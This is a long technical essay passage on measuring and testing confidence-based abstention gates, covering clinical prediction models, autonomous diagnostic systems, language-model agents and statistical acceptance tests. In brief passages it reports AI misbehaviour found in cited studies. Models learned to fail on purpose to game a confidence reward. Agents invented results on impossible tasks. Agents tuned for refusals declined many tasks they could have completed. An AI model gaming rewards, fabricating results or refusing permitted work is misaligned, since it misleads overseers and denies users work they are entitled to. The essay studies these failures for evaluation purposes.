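Suppose a perfectly calibrated model assigns a risk of 1% to 900 patients and 50% to another 100. Nine patients in the first group and 50 in the second have the condition. The AUC is 0.90, and answering for everyone gives an error rate of 5.9%. A gate that refers the second group lowers the error rate on the remaining patients to 1%, but the AUC on those patients falls to 0.50 because they all have the same predicted risk. The model's ECE is 0.57 on patients with the condition and 0.04 on the others. The pattern in the study, a large calibration error on the rarer class and a falling AUC, can therefore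 occur when the model is perfectly calibrated and the gate is useful.

Someone choosing a model for one condition also needs to compare models on that condition. The study's detailed results allow this comparison for MedFuse and the records-only model. The model with the higher selective AUC also had the lower ECE on patients with the condition for 21 of the 25 conditions, the lower overall ECE for only four, and the higher ordinary AUC for all 25. Ordinary AUC has an advantage here because it is the same kind of measure as selective AUC, and some of the differences between the models are tiny. Still, ECE on patients with the condition was no better a guide to selective AUC than ordinary AUC was.

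The reweighted model is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the training and kept the conditions the same. MedFuse's error on patients with the condition fell by more than 80%, and its average selective AUC rose from 0.705 to 0.764. But Lechuga López and colleagues describe the gains across the three architectures as small, inconsistent between conditions and rarely statistically significant.

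Even a consistent gain would be hard to attribute to calibration. Extra weight on rare conditions tends to raise their predicted risks, which changes the patients who fall near 0.5 and are therefore referred by the gate. The reweighted MedFuse also had more than twice the overall ECE of the original. That could make a gate with a cost-based threshold perform worse, but the study didn't calculate a gate cost.

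### Net benefit at a stated threshold

Clinical researchers have a standard measure of the value of decisions, called net benefit. It starts from the risk t at which a doctor would just be willing to treat a patient. For n patients,

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t)

A patient whose predicted risk is at or above t is a true positive if they have the disease and a false positive if they do not. The factor t/(1 − t) is the harm of an unnecessary treatment as a fraction of the benefit of a necessary one. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive.

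Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate the measure with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, often with a threshold of 10%. The test data covered 894 women, of whom 434 had malignant tumours. ADNEX put 578 women at or above the threshold, 414 with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones. Its net benefit was therefore

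414/894 − (164/894) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443

Advanced surgery for everyone would have had a net benefit of 434/894 − (460/894) × (1/9) = 0.428, and advanced surgery for no one a net benefit of zero. ADNEX's net benefit was 0.014 higher than that of advanced surgery for everyone. Using ADNEX spared 296 women with benign tumours the advanced operation but missed 20 malignant tumours. If one missed malignancy counts as much as nine unnecessary advanced operations, the 296 avoided operations offset about 33 missed malignancies. Subtracting the 20 that ADNEX missed leaves a net gain equivalent to detecting about 13 more malignancies among the 894 women.

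Net benefit converts directly into gate cost. Suppose a gate assigns conservative surgery when the predicted risk of malignancy is below t, and refers everyone else to a specialist at a cost of t. A missed malignancy costs 1. Then

gate cost = prevalence − (1 − t) × net benefit

For ADNEX this is 0.485 − 0.9 × 0.443 = 0.087, compared with 0.100 for referring every woman. On the same patients and at the same threshold, the two measures always rank models in the same order.

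ADNEX underestimated risk in these women, who had 23% more malignancies than it predicted. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated it on the same data and recalculated every measure. The last three rows of the table apply this gate's definition to their results.

| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
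| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 |
| Coverage | 35% | 22% |
| Accepted-case error rate | 6.3% | 3.5% |
| Gate cost | 0.087 | 0.086 |

Recalibration reduced the ECE by four fifths but hardly changed the value of the decisions. It moved 118 women from below the 10% threshold to above it, and 13 of them (11%) had malignant tumours. Because that rate is so close to the threshold, it makes almost no difference which operation the group receives. Neither the fall in ECE nor the improvement in the Brier score would have shown how small the effect on decisions was.

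Calibration could matter much more at another threshold. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend plotting a decision curve, which shows net benefit over the range of thresholds that clinicians consider reasonable. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, and the original model did better than both fixed policies throughout that range. A threshold-weighted proper score would instead average over the range to give a single number.

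Instead of trusting the probabilities, an operator can search for the threshold that minimises the total harm from errors. When a missed malignancy was counted as nine times as harmful as an unnecessary operation, the best threshold was 6% before recalibration and 15% afterwards. The minimum harm was the same in both cases, because recalibration did not change the order of the women's predicted risks.

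### What the clinical guidance recommends

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. They asked whether each measure was proper, and whether it described either statistical performance or the value of decisions without mixing the two. Seventeen measures met both criteria, including the Brier score, the log score, ECE, the AUC and net benefit. Classification accuracy failed because it is improper at most clinically relevant thresholds. For example, recalibration improved ADNEX's probabilities but lowered its accuracy at the 10% threshold from 79% to 69%.

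The final version appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). It recommends that every study report the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the outcome.

In the preprint, Van Calster and colleagues classify both the Brier score and ECE as acceptable but not essential. They object that ECE conceals the nature and direction of miscalibration, which a plot would show. They find the Brier score less informative than separate assessments of discrimination and calibration, but useful for comparing models on the same data. They also say that good discrimination and calibration aren't enough to justify using a model for decisions. For that, they require a measure that accounts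 for the consequences of errors.

The preprint is wrong to classify ECE as strictly proper, as Model A's ECE of zero shows. The mistake doesn't affect the recommendations, since none of them depends on ECE. It correctly describes net benefit, like other scores at a single threshold, as proper but not strictly proper.

Net benefit still depends on assumptions about how people will use the model. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Diagnosis in the Internet of Medical Things*, a survey of diagnostic systems, a decision curve depends on plausible clinical preferences and can't replace a prospective study of the workflow. The survey also recommends reporting coverage alongside performance on the patients a system keeps. If a study reports only accuracy on those patients, a hospital can't estimate how many referrals its clinicians would have to handle.

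### Systems that act without a clinician

IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorized in April 2018, screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease at primary care clinics. It recommends an eye specialist for patients with a positive result and another test in 12 months for the others. No clinician has to read the images first.

The trial behind the authorization, led by Michael Abràmoff, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. It mainly measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. It also measured how often the system could obtain usable images. The system had to reach at least 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, but it did not have to meet a threshold for Brier score or ECE.

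Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. IDx-DR detected 173 of them, or 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the other 621, or 89.5%. In total it cleared 581 people, 25 of them wrongly. Treated as a gate that decides those 581 cases and refers the rest, it had a coverage of 71% and an accepted-case error rate of 4.3%.

The accepted-case error rate depends on how common the disease is, which sensitivity and specificity don't measure. The disease affected 24% of the people in the trial. At a clinic where it affected 10%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an error rate of about 1.5%.

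ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is closer to referral by confidence. It reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. It received European certification for autonomous use in 2022. Plesner and colleagues tested it on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals and published the results in *Radiology* in 2023. They also used sensitivity and specificity, measured against labels set by three specialist radiologists.

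The system's sensitivity to abnormal X-rays was 99.1%, since it referred 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images to a radiologist. But it would have reported only 130 X-rays by itself, 120 normal and 10 abnormal, which gives a coverage of 8.5% and an accepted-case error rate of 7.7%. The sensitivity was high mainly because the system referred nearly everything, so it is a poor guide to the system's accuracy on the X-rays that no radiologist would have seen.

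Only one of the ten missed X-rays showed a critical abnormality, so how serious 7.7% is depends on which errors count. If every missed abnormality has a loss of 1, letting the classifier act alone is worthwhile only when a radiologist's reading has a loss above 0.077. If only critical abnormalities count, that threshold falls to 0.008.

These calculations assume the radiologist would have been right. In the original hospital reports on the same patients, radiologists noted only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. A fair comparison would count the radiologists' errors on the 130 X-rays the system kept, and include the expected loss from such errors in the loss for abstaining.

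## Evaluations of language models and agents

An image classifier calculates a probability for every class, so its confidence is easy to find. A language model produces text, so a tester has to choose how to get a confidence from it. The tester also has to decide what the confidence refers to, especially for an agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, because an agent can be right about its next step but wrong about the task.

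### How testers obtain a confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model gives this number after its reasoning and answer, so both can influence the number. Testers can also average the model's probabilities for the tokens (words or parts of words) it wrote, either in the last step or over the whole run. In a method called P(True), testers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities of the replies "True" and "False".

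After an agent finishes a task, testers often ask it to score its confidence that it succeeded. An abstention rule can use that score to withhold a report, but not to undo a refund the agent has already issued.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, compared several of these methods on agents that write code to call their tools. They also fitted a logistic regression to 48 features of the token probabilities, such as how the probabilities change from step to step. The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields.

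| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
| Token probabilities, last step | 0.686 | 0.561 | 0.604 |
| Token probabilities, whole run | 0.685 | 0.560 | 0.551 |
| Regression on 48 features | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

The regression's confidence estimates had a 95% lower ECE and an 83% lower Brier score than the stated confidence, but their AUC was hardly higher. Most of the improvement must have come from lowering the confidence to match a low success rate. This helps an operator because a gate would no longer use badly inflated numbers, but the gate still couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones much better than before.

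### This step or the whole task

Good calibration on single steps doesn't guarantee good calibration on whole tasks. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, prove this with a task of two steps whose results both depend on the same fair coin. The task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, but never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. A confidence of 0.5 in each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases, but multiplying the two gives a task confidence of 0.25, which is wrong in both. The steps also have the same ECE and the same Brier score in both cases, so neither measure can validate an abstention rule for the task unless testers compute it on task outcomes.

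Real errors tend to cluster. Lin and colleagues ran an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with a limit of 50 steps. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of completing all 20 without a mistake, but the agent did so 62% of the time.

They also asked agents at every step to estimate the chance that the whole task would succeed. On 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents, an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B was underconfident by 0.17 at the first step and overconfident by 0.32 in the few runs that reached a sixth. Recalibration on the pooled steps lowered its ECE over all steps from 0.125 to 0.028 but barely changed the late overconfidence, so it would help little with a gate near the end of the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on more of the same questions, 72% against 66%, but it was overconfident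 at every step and its ECE was 0.248.

An ALFWorld run with the small model Llama-3.1-8B shows how both measures can mislead.

| Forecast of task success | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| Stated by the agent, then recalibrated | below 0.001 | 0.098 | 0.498 |
| Product of the step confidences | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.662 |
| Calculated from the step number alone | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

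The agent's stated confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed. The recalibration could not reverse this order, so it moved all the forecasts close to 11%, the success rate over all steps. ECE ranks this nearly constant forecast first. The Brier score correctly ranks the forecast from the step number above the constant, but it also ranks the constant above the product of step confidences, which contains information about success. The product lost more through miscalibration than it gained through discrimination, so a suitable recalibration would put it ahead of the constant.

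Forecasting from the step count worked well because failing agents run to the step limit while successful ones finish early. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any agent's confidence with a forecast that uses only the step number. Confidence in single steps gave little warning either. Llama's confidence in its action averaged 0.84 at its first mistake, close to its usual level, even though only 8% of the runs with a mistake succeeded.

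### Fifteen models as agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 τ-bench tasks, in which the agent handles bookings and refunds for an airline's customers. The researchers ran every task five times and asked the agent afterwards how confident it was that it had succeeded.

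They calculated ECE, the AUC of confidence and the Brier score, but summarised what they call predictability using only 1 minus the Brier score. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models on both benchmarks. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones.

ECE alone would have shown steady progress on both benchmarks. On GAIA, agents had mainly become more realistic about how often they fail, but a buyer looking only at ECE could have concluded that they had become better at recognising their own failures. The AUC alone would not have shown that gain in realism, which matters for a gate with a fixed threshold. The Brier score reflects both properties, so it is the best single summary of the three.

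But the Brier score also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent gives every task the same confidence, equal to its overall success rate. Its predictability score is 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time, although its confidence doesn't help anyone find the failures in either case. Rabanser and colleagues want their reliability measures to be independent of accuracy, but this one isn't, so part of any increase in the score between model generations may just come from higher task success.

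Agents often solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. If an agent succeeds on 60% of its attempts at a task, the best forecast before an attempt is 0.6. A self-assessment afterwards can be more accurate, because the agent has seen how the attempt went.

None of these results tests a gate at a stated threshold, and the τ-bench sample is too small to test a strict one. Even if a gate accepted all 26 tasks and the agent succeeded on every one, the result would still be compatible with a true error rate of 11% at 95% confidence.

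### Training confidence against the eventual outcome

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents based on Qwen2.5-7B to state, at every step, the chance that the current attempt would succeed. The agent makes several attempts at each task. The outcome of an attempt, y, then serves as the label for all its steps, and a confidence of c earns 1 − (c − y)², which is the Brier score turned into a reward. Success earns a reward of its own, which removes the temptation to fail on purpose with zero confidence. (The experiments in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* found that models can learn that trick on practical datasets when the reward allows it.)

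The table shows the results of live training on ALFWorld. The four trained versions differ in the terms added to the Brier reward or in how that reward weights successes and failures. The last row gives calculated results for an agent that always reports 0.057, the share of steps that belonged to successful attempts.

| | ECE, all steps | Brier score, all steps | AUC, first three steps | Success among the most confident 10% of early steps |
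|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.419 | 0.250 | 0.689 | 49% |
| Brier reward with spread term | 0.115 | 0.052 | 0.761 | 56% |
| Balanced Brier reward | 0.114 | 0.054 | 0.765 | 61% |
| Brier reward with dispersion term | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.790 | 64% |
| Balanced reward with dispersion term | 0.053 | 0.047 | 0.737 | 66% |
| Constant 0.057 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.500 | 20% |

ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but Hathidara points out that much of the improvement in both ECE and the Brier score came from learning the base rate. The constant forecast beats every trained agent on ECE, equals one of them on the Brier score, and comes close to the other three. The last two columns give better evidence that training taught the agent something useful.

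Those columns can also be used to work out when a gate based on the agent's confidence would be useful. If a failed attempt has a loss of 1, letting the agent continue on its most confident tenth of early steps is worthwhile only if the loss from handing over to a human is greater than the failure rate on those steps. That rate was 0.51 before training and 0.34 for the best trained agent. Training therefore widened the range of handover losses for which the gate is useful, but the gate would still not be worthwhile if the loss from a handover were a twentieth of the loss from a failure.

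On ALFWorld, the agent learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. It did not detectably improve at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, although it showed some sign of this in the early steps on a second environment, TextWorld. The agent's confidence would therefore be more useful to an operator for deciding which tasks to give it than for deciding when to interrupt it.

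The spread term has a side effect that matters for gates. It adds 0.4c(1 − c) to the reward to keep confidence away from 0 and 1. If q is the true chance of success, then

expected reward for confidence = 1 − q(1 − q) − (c − q)² + 0.4c(1 − c)

This is highest at c = (q + 0.2)/1.4. An agent certain of success would do best to report 0.86, so it would never pass a gate at 0.95. When the true chance of success is 0.057, the best report is 0.18, which may be why the ECE of this version stayed above 0.11. The distortion preserves the order of the confidences, and an operator could undo it by using 1.4c − 0.2 instead of c.

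### Whether the reward has to be proper

Hathidara also compared six rewards for confidence on recorded runs of WebShop, an online shopping task. The three strictly proper rewards gave AUCs of 0.882 (spherical score), 0.864 (Brier score) and 0.828 (log score). The absolute difference |c − y|, which is improper, gave 0.839. A reward based only on ranking gave 0.845, and one based on decisions gave 0.820. The confidence intervals overlapped. Training without a reward for confidence gave 0.559.

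For learning to rank cases, then, whether the agent received any reward for its confidence mattered much more than which formula the reward used. The training algorithm also mattered more than the formula. With the same reward, one algorithm reached AUCs of 0.80 and 0.88 in two runs, and another reached only 0.61 and 0.68.

The comparison provides almost no evidence about whether propriety matters, because the AUC depends only on the order of the confidences and propriety concerns their values. The absolute difference encourages an agent to claim certainty in the likelier outcome. An agent that learned to do this could still have a good AUC, but a gate at 0.95 would let it act whenever success was more likely than failure. The ranking reward doesn't tie the confidence to any particular frequency. Testing whether propriety matters would require comparing the six agents' calibration or, better,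 their gate costs at several thresholds.

### Benchmarks that penalise errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in a benchmark's instructions. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit the rule) and 9 at 0.9. A model then does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above t.

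This score is the gate cost on another scale. With a = 1 − t as the cost of an abstention,

benchmark score = 1 − gate cost / a

The score is positive only if the model does better than never answering. At a threshold of 0.95, where a wrong answer loses 19 points, the constructed Models A, B and C would score 0, −0.12 and 0.48. Such a benchmark therefore ranks the models as an operator with that threshold would want.

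Few models have done well on such tests. Ravikumar cites a 2025 index with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, on which only three of 36 models scored above zero. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

A benchmark with one stated penalty tests one threshold, but a trainer can combine many. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves that integrating the benchmark score over thresholds, with any continuous positive weights that keep the integral finite, gives a strictly proper reward that also favours the best answer. Weights proportional to 1 − t give the reward of Damani and colleagues, which is correctness minus the Brier score. That reward therefore trains a model for all thresholds at once. With equal weights, a reported confidence of p earns p for a right answer and p + ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, which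 punishes confident mistakes more heavily.

### Models that have to apply the threshold themselves

When the threshold is in the prompt, the model has to estimate its chance of being right and apply the rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested these abilities separately in 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 had gate costs between 0.31 and 0.52, worse than the 0.25 for never answering.

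The wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the threshold did. On 500 questions, adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should raise it.

Poor confidence estimates can't be the whole explanation. In another test, Moon gave the models a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Testing their calibration would not have revealed this fault.

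Larger models respond more to the stated threshold, though not necessarily well. Moon describes a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored below a model that always abstains. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes training models to follow whatever threshold the prompt states, after an earlier attempt failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds.

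Agents can also recognise a problem without acting on it. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 agents deliberately impossible or ambiguous computer tasks, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agents identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks, but in only 26 did they also decline in the required way, for the right reason and without inventing a result.

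Chen and colleagues then searched for better versions of the software around the model (its prompts, control code and stopping rules). One search rewarded only correct refusals, while another also rewarded completing possible tasks. In a separate test, they asked each version how likely a task was to be possible. The table shows results on new customer-service tasks.

| | Original software | Tuned for refusals only | Tuned for refusals and completion |
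|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.308 | 0.220 | 0.242 |
| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.227 | 0.233 |
| AUC | 0.631 | 0.858 | 0.825 |
| Possible tasks completed | 59% | 28% | 59% |

All three measures slightly favour the version that completed 9 of the 32 possible tasks over the one that completed 19. With one run of each task, the completion rates are imprecise, and the differences in confidence between the two tuned versions are within the noise. But the drop in completed tasks is large, and it could not be predicted from the confidence scores. The stated probabilities had no influence on what the agents did. If a model decides for itself when to abstain, testers have to score those decisions, however good its confidence looks.

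### A better Brier score and a worse gate

Ordinary software outside the model can instead decide when to abstain, releasing an answer only if its confidence is above a threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) tested this approach with Qwen3-14B on short factual questions, comparing two ways of assigning confidence to the same answers. The baseline was the model's own P(True), recalibrated on 500 questions. The other was a selector, a copy of the model trained on 8,000 of the original's answers to predict which were right.

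The selector did better on TriviaQA, the source of its training questions. Average coverage at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while the error rate on accepted cases across both thresholds fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Terven and colleagues then applied both methods to a second question set, NQ-Open, without refitting them. The table shows the gates at 0.85, where never acting gives a loss of 0.150.

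| | TriviaQA, baseline | TriviaQA, selector | NQ-Open, baseline | NQ-Open, selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.189 | 0.154 | 0.237 | 0.172 |
| AUC of confidence | 0.779 | 0.852 | 0.648 | 0.787 |
| Coverage | 0.1% | 20.9% | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| Accepted-case error rate | 0% | 11.3% | 100% | 33.8% |
| Gate cost | 0.150 | 0.142 | 0.152 | 0.158 |

On NQ-Open, the selector had a much better Brier score and AUC than the baseline but a higher gate cost, and both had a higher gate cost than never acting. This is the same pattern as Models A and B, but in a real system. The baseline added little gate cost because it released only one answer, which was wrong. The selector released about 22 answers in each of its three training runs, with reported confidences above 0.85, and a third were wrong. At a threshold of 0.65, the selector had a lower gate cost than the baseline on both sets of questions,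 though on NQ-Open its gate cost was still higher than that of never acting.

The numbers at 0.85 are too small to prove that the baseline is the better gate there, but they show that an operator couldn't have used the Brier score to choose between the two at that threshold, or to decide whether either was worth using.

Terven and colleagues also tried training the model itself to abstain, using a reward equal to *a* minus the gate cost. The results varied too much between runs to show a consistent benefit, possibly because the training algorithm compares several replies to the same question. If every reply is an answer rather than an abstention, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, which the comparison cancels out. The model learns about the penalty for errors only from groups that include both answers and abstentions.

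### Mistakes in the answer key

Automatic grading accounts for some of these failures. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched a listed answer. One person, working from labels proposed by ChatGPT, reviewed 150 responses and found that 40 of those marked wrong were right. The sample wasn't representative, so it can't be used to estimate the overall rate of grading errors. Correcting just these errors brought the selector's average result on NQ-Open too close to that of never acting for the data to distinguish them.

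Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. Calibration was among the results that improved most on the verified tasks compared with the full set. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Errors in the answer key matter most at high thresholds. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. If each error caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a model that answered every question correctly with a confidence of 1 would have a measured ECE, Brier score and gate cost of 0.065. At a threshold of 0.95, the model would fail the test because never acting has a lower gate cost, 0.050.

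## Acceptance tests and the rules regulators set

An operator who knows which threshold the gate will use can test it directly and skip both measures. The operator fixes the model and threshold, collects fresh cases of the kind the gate will meet, and has someone check every answer the gate accepts. The share of accepted answers that are wrong only estimates the true error rate among accepted cases, so the operator calculates an upper bound on that rate. A 95% bound falls below the true rate in at most 5% of such tests. If the bound is below the loss assigned to an abstention, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the gate causes less loss than never acting.

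### How many cases the test needs

If the true error rate is u, the chance that n accepted cases contain no errors is (1 − u)ⁿ. When a test finds no errors, the 95% upper bound is the value of u that makes this chance 5%, so

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − u)

A bound of 1% therefore needs 299 accepted cases without an error, and a bound of 0.1% needs 2,995. For the 1% bound, one error raises the requirement to 473 cases and two raise it to 628.

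Clopper and Pearson published this exact method in 1934, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* describes it as the tightest possible numerical bound for such a test. Hoeffding's inequality is simpler but much weaker when errors are rare. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that estimates of accepted-case error become unstable at low coverage. Zhou and Wang (2026) derive a formula from the same inequality in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*. With that formula, a 1% bound would need 14,979 accepted cases without an error.

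Only accepted cases count towards these totals, so lower coverage means collecting more cases. The table gives average numbers for a test without errors.

| Coverage | Cases to collect for a 1% bound | Cases to collect for a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 60% | 499 | 4,992 |
| 20% | 1,495 | 14,975 |
| 5% | 5,980 | 59,900 |

The number of answers to check stays the same, because nobody has to label the cases on which the gate abstains. But a hospital that sees few suitable patients may wait a long time for enough accepted cases.

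For the constructed models at a threshold of 0.95, an operator needs to show only that the error rate is below 5%. Getting 181 accepted cases takes about 300 cases in total at 60% coverage, and a gate passes if it makes at most four errors on those 181. Model C, with a true error rate of 1%, would pass about 96% of the time, and Model B, with a true error rate of 6%, would pass about 1% of the time. Model A can't pass because it accepts nothing.

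The test needs more accepted cases when the true error rate is close to the limit. A gate with a true error rate of 4% would need about 2,700 accepted cases for an 80% chance of showing that its rate is below 5%.

### Choosing the threshold on the same cases

The bound is valid only if the tester chose the threshold without looking at the errors in the test cases. A tester who tries many thresholds and keeps one that passes will tend to pick one where the sample happened to contain few errors. If each unsafe threshold has a 5% chance of passing, trying hundreds creates many chances of a false pass.

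Developers often make the worse mistake of choosing the threshold from the observed error rate without calculating a bound. Zhou and Wang simulated this with 200 cases and a 5% limit. The true error rate exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. Even a single threshold fixed in advance, with a true error rate exactly at the limit, would look acceptable about half the time. Searching for the threshold with the highest coverage increases the risk of choosing one that exceeds the limit.

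The simplest fix is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which uses a proof checker to help select answers to mathematics problems, shows that the test on the second set then needs no correction. The two sets have to stay strictly separate, and they no longer are if a vendor fails the test, adjusts the threshold and tries again on the same cases.

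Geifman and El-Yaniv's guaranteed-risk selection (2017) uses the same set of cases to choose the threshold and to bound the error rate. It sorts the cases by confidence and runs a binary search for the threshold. With 1,000 cases the search takes ten steps, so the bound computed at each step is allowed only a tenth of the total failure probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to guarantee an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% probability. On another 5,000 images, the gate accepted 79%, with an error rate of 0.92% among those accepted. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a gate on the same type of network accepted only 23% of images when the error rate of the top answer was limited to 2%.

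The proof of that method has a gap because it treats the ten thresholds as fixed in advance, when each one after the first depends on the earlier results. The argument still works for a pass or fail at a set limit if the true error rate falls steadily as the threshold rises. Otherwise, the correction would have to cover every threshold the search might have visited.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by treating each threshold as a separate hypothesis, "the error rate here is above the limit", and correcting for the number of hypotheses. One version tests the thresholds in an order fixed in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. This version needs no correction, because testing stops if the first unsafe threshold in the sequence fails, so a false pass can occur only if that threshold passes. The chance of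 a false pass is therefore no greater than in a single test.

| How the tester chooses the threshold | Chance of a false pass allowed at each threshold | Error-free accepted cases for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| In advance, or on separate cases | 5% | 299 |
| Fixed sequence, stopping at the first failure | 5% | 299 |
| Binary search over 1,000 cases | 0.5% | 528 |
| Any of 1,000 thresholds, with equal correction | 0.005% | 986 |

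Stopping at the first failure can end testing too early, because the strictest thresholds come first and accept the fewest cases, which makes them hard to pass. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which the strictest threshold failed and ended the sequence, although later ones would have passed. In an image experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 cases.

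All these procedures work with any model and any confidence score, however badly calibrated. They assume that the test cases are independent draws from the same population as the cases in use. If the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones, the procedures usually produce a gate that always abstains. When Zhou and Wang tested detectors of faulty machine sounds, whose AUC was at most 0.65, every valid rule abstained on almost everything at error limits up to 20%.

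### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal risk control gives a different guarantee, which limits the average loss. The operator sets the limit α, and the procedure uses n labelled cases to choose a setting. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the expected loss on the next case is then at most α, provided that the loss never rises as the setting becomes stricter. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this expectation averages over both the labelled cases and the next case, so some samples of labelled cases can lead to a setting with an expected loss well above α if others lead to one with a loss well below it. An operator who will deploy a single gate may prefer the guarantee from *Learn then Test*, under which at most 5% of samples lead to an unsafe gate.

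Accepted-case error also fails the condition on the loss. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, writes it as a loss of 1 for an accepted wrong answer, 0 for an accepted right answer and α for an abstention. This is the gate cost with an abstention penalty of α, and its average is at most α exactly when the accepted-case error rate is at most α. A stricter threshold can turn an accepted right answer into an abstention, which raises the loss from 0 to α.

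*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes two earlier ways around this. One replaces each case's loss with its largest value at any stricter threshold. For this gate, every accepted right answer would then have a loss of α, so the average could never fall below α and the procedure would always abstain. The other smooths out the rises in the average loss, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data.

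Angelopoulos measures how much the chosen threshold changes when one case is left out, and allows for the resulting increase in loss, β. On ImageNet, with 1,000 labelled cases and a target accuracy of 90%, β was 0.006, and the correction raised accuracy on accepted cases from just under 90% to just over. *Learn then Test* was more conservative and its results varied more. Angelopoulos adds β directly to the error rate on accepted cases, but β is an average over all cases, so it should first be divided by coverage. At 10% coverage, a β of 0.006 would add up to 0.06 to that error rate.

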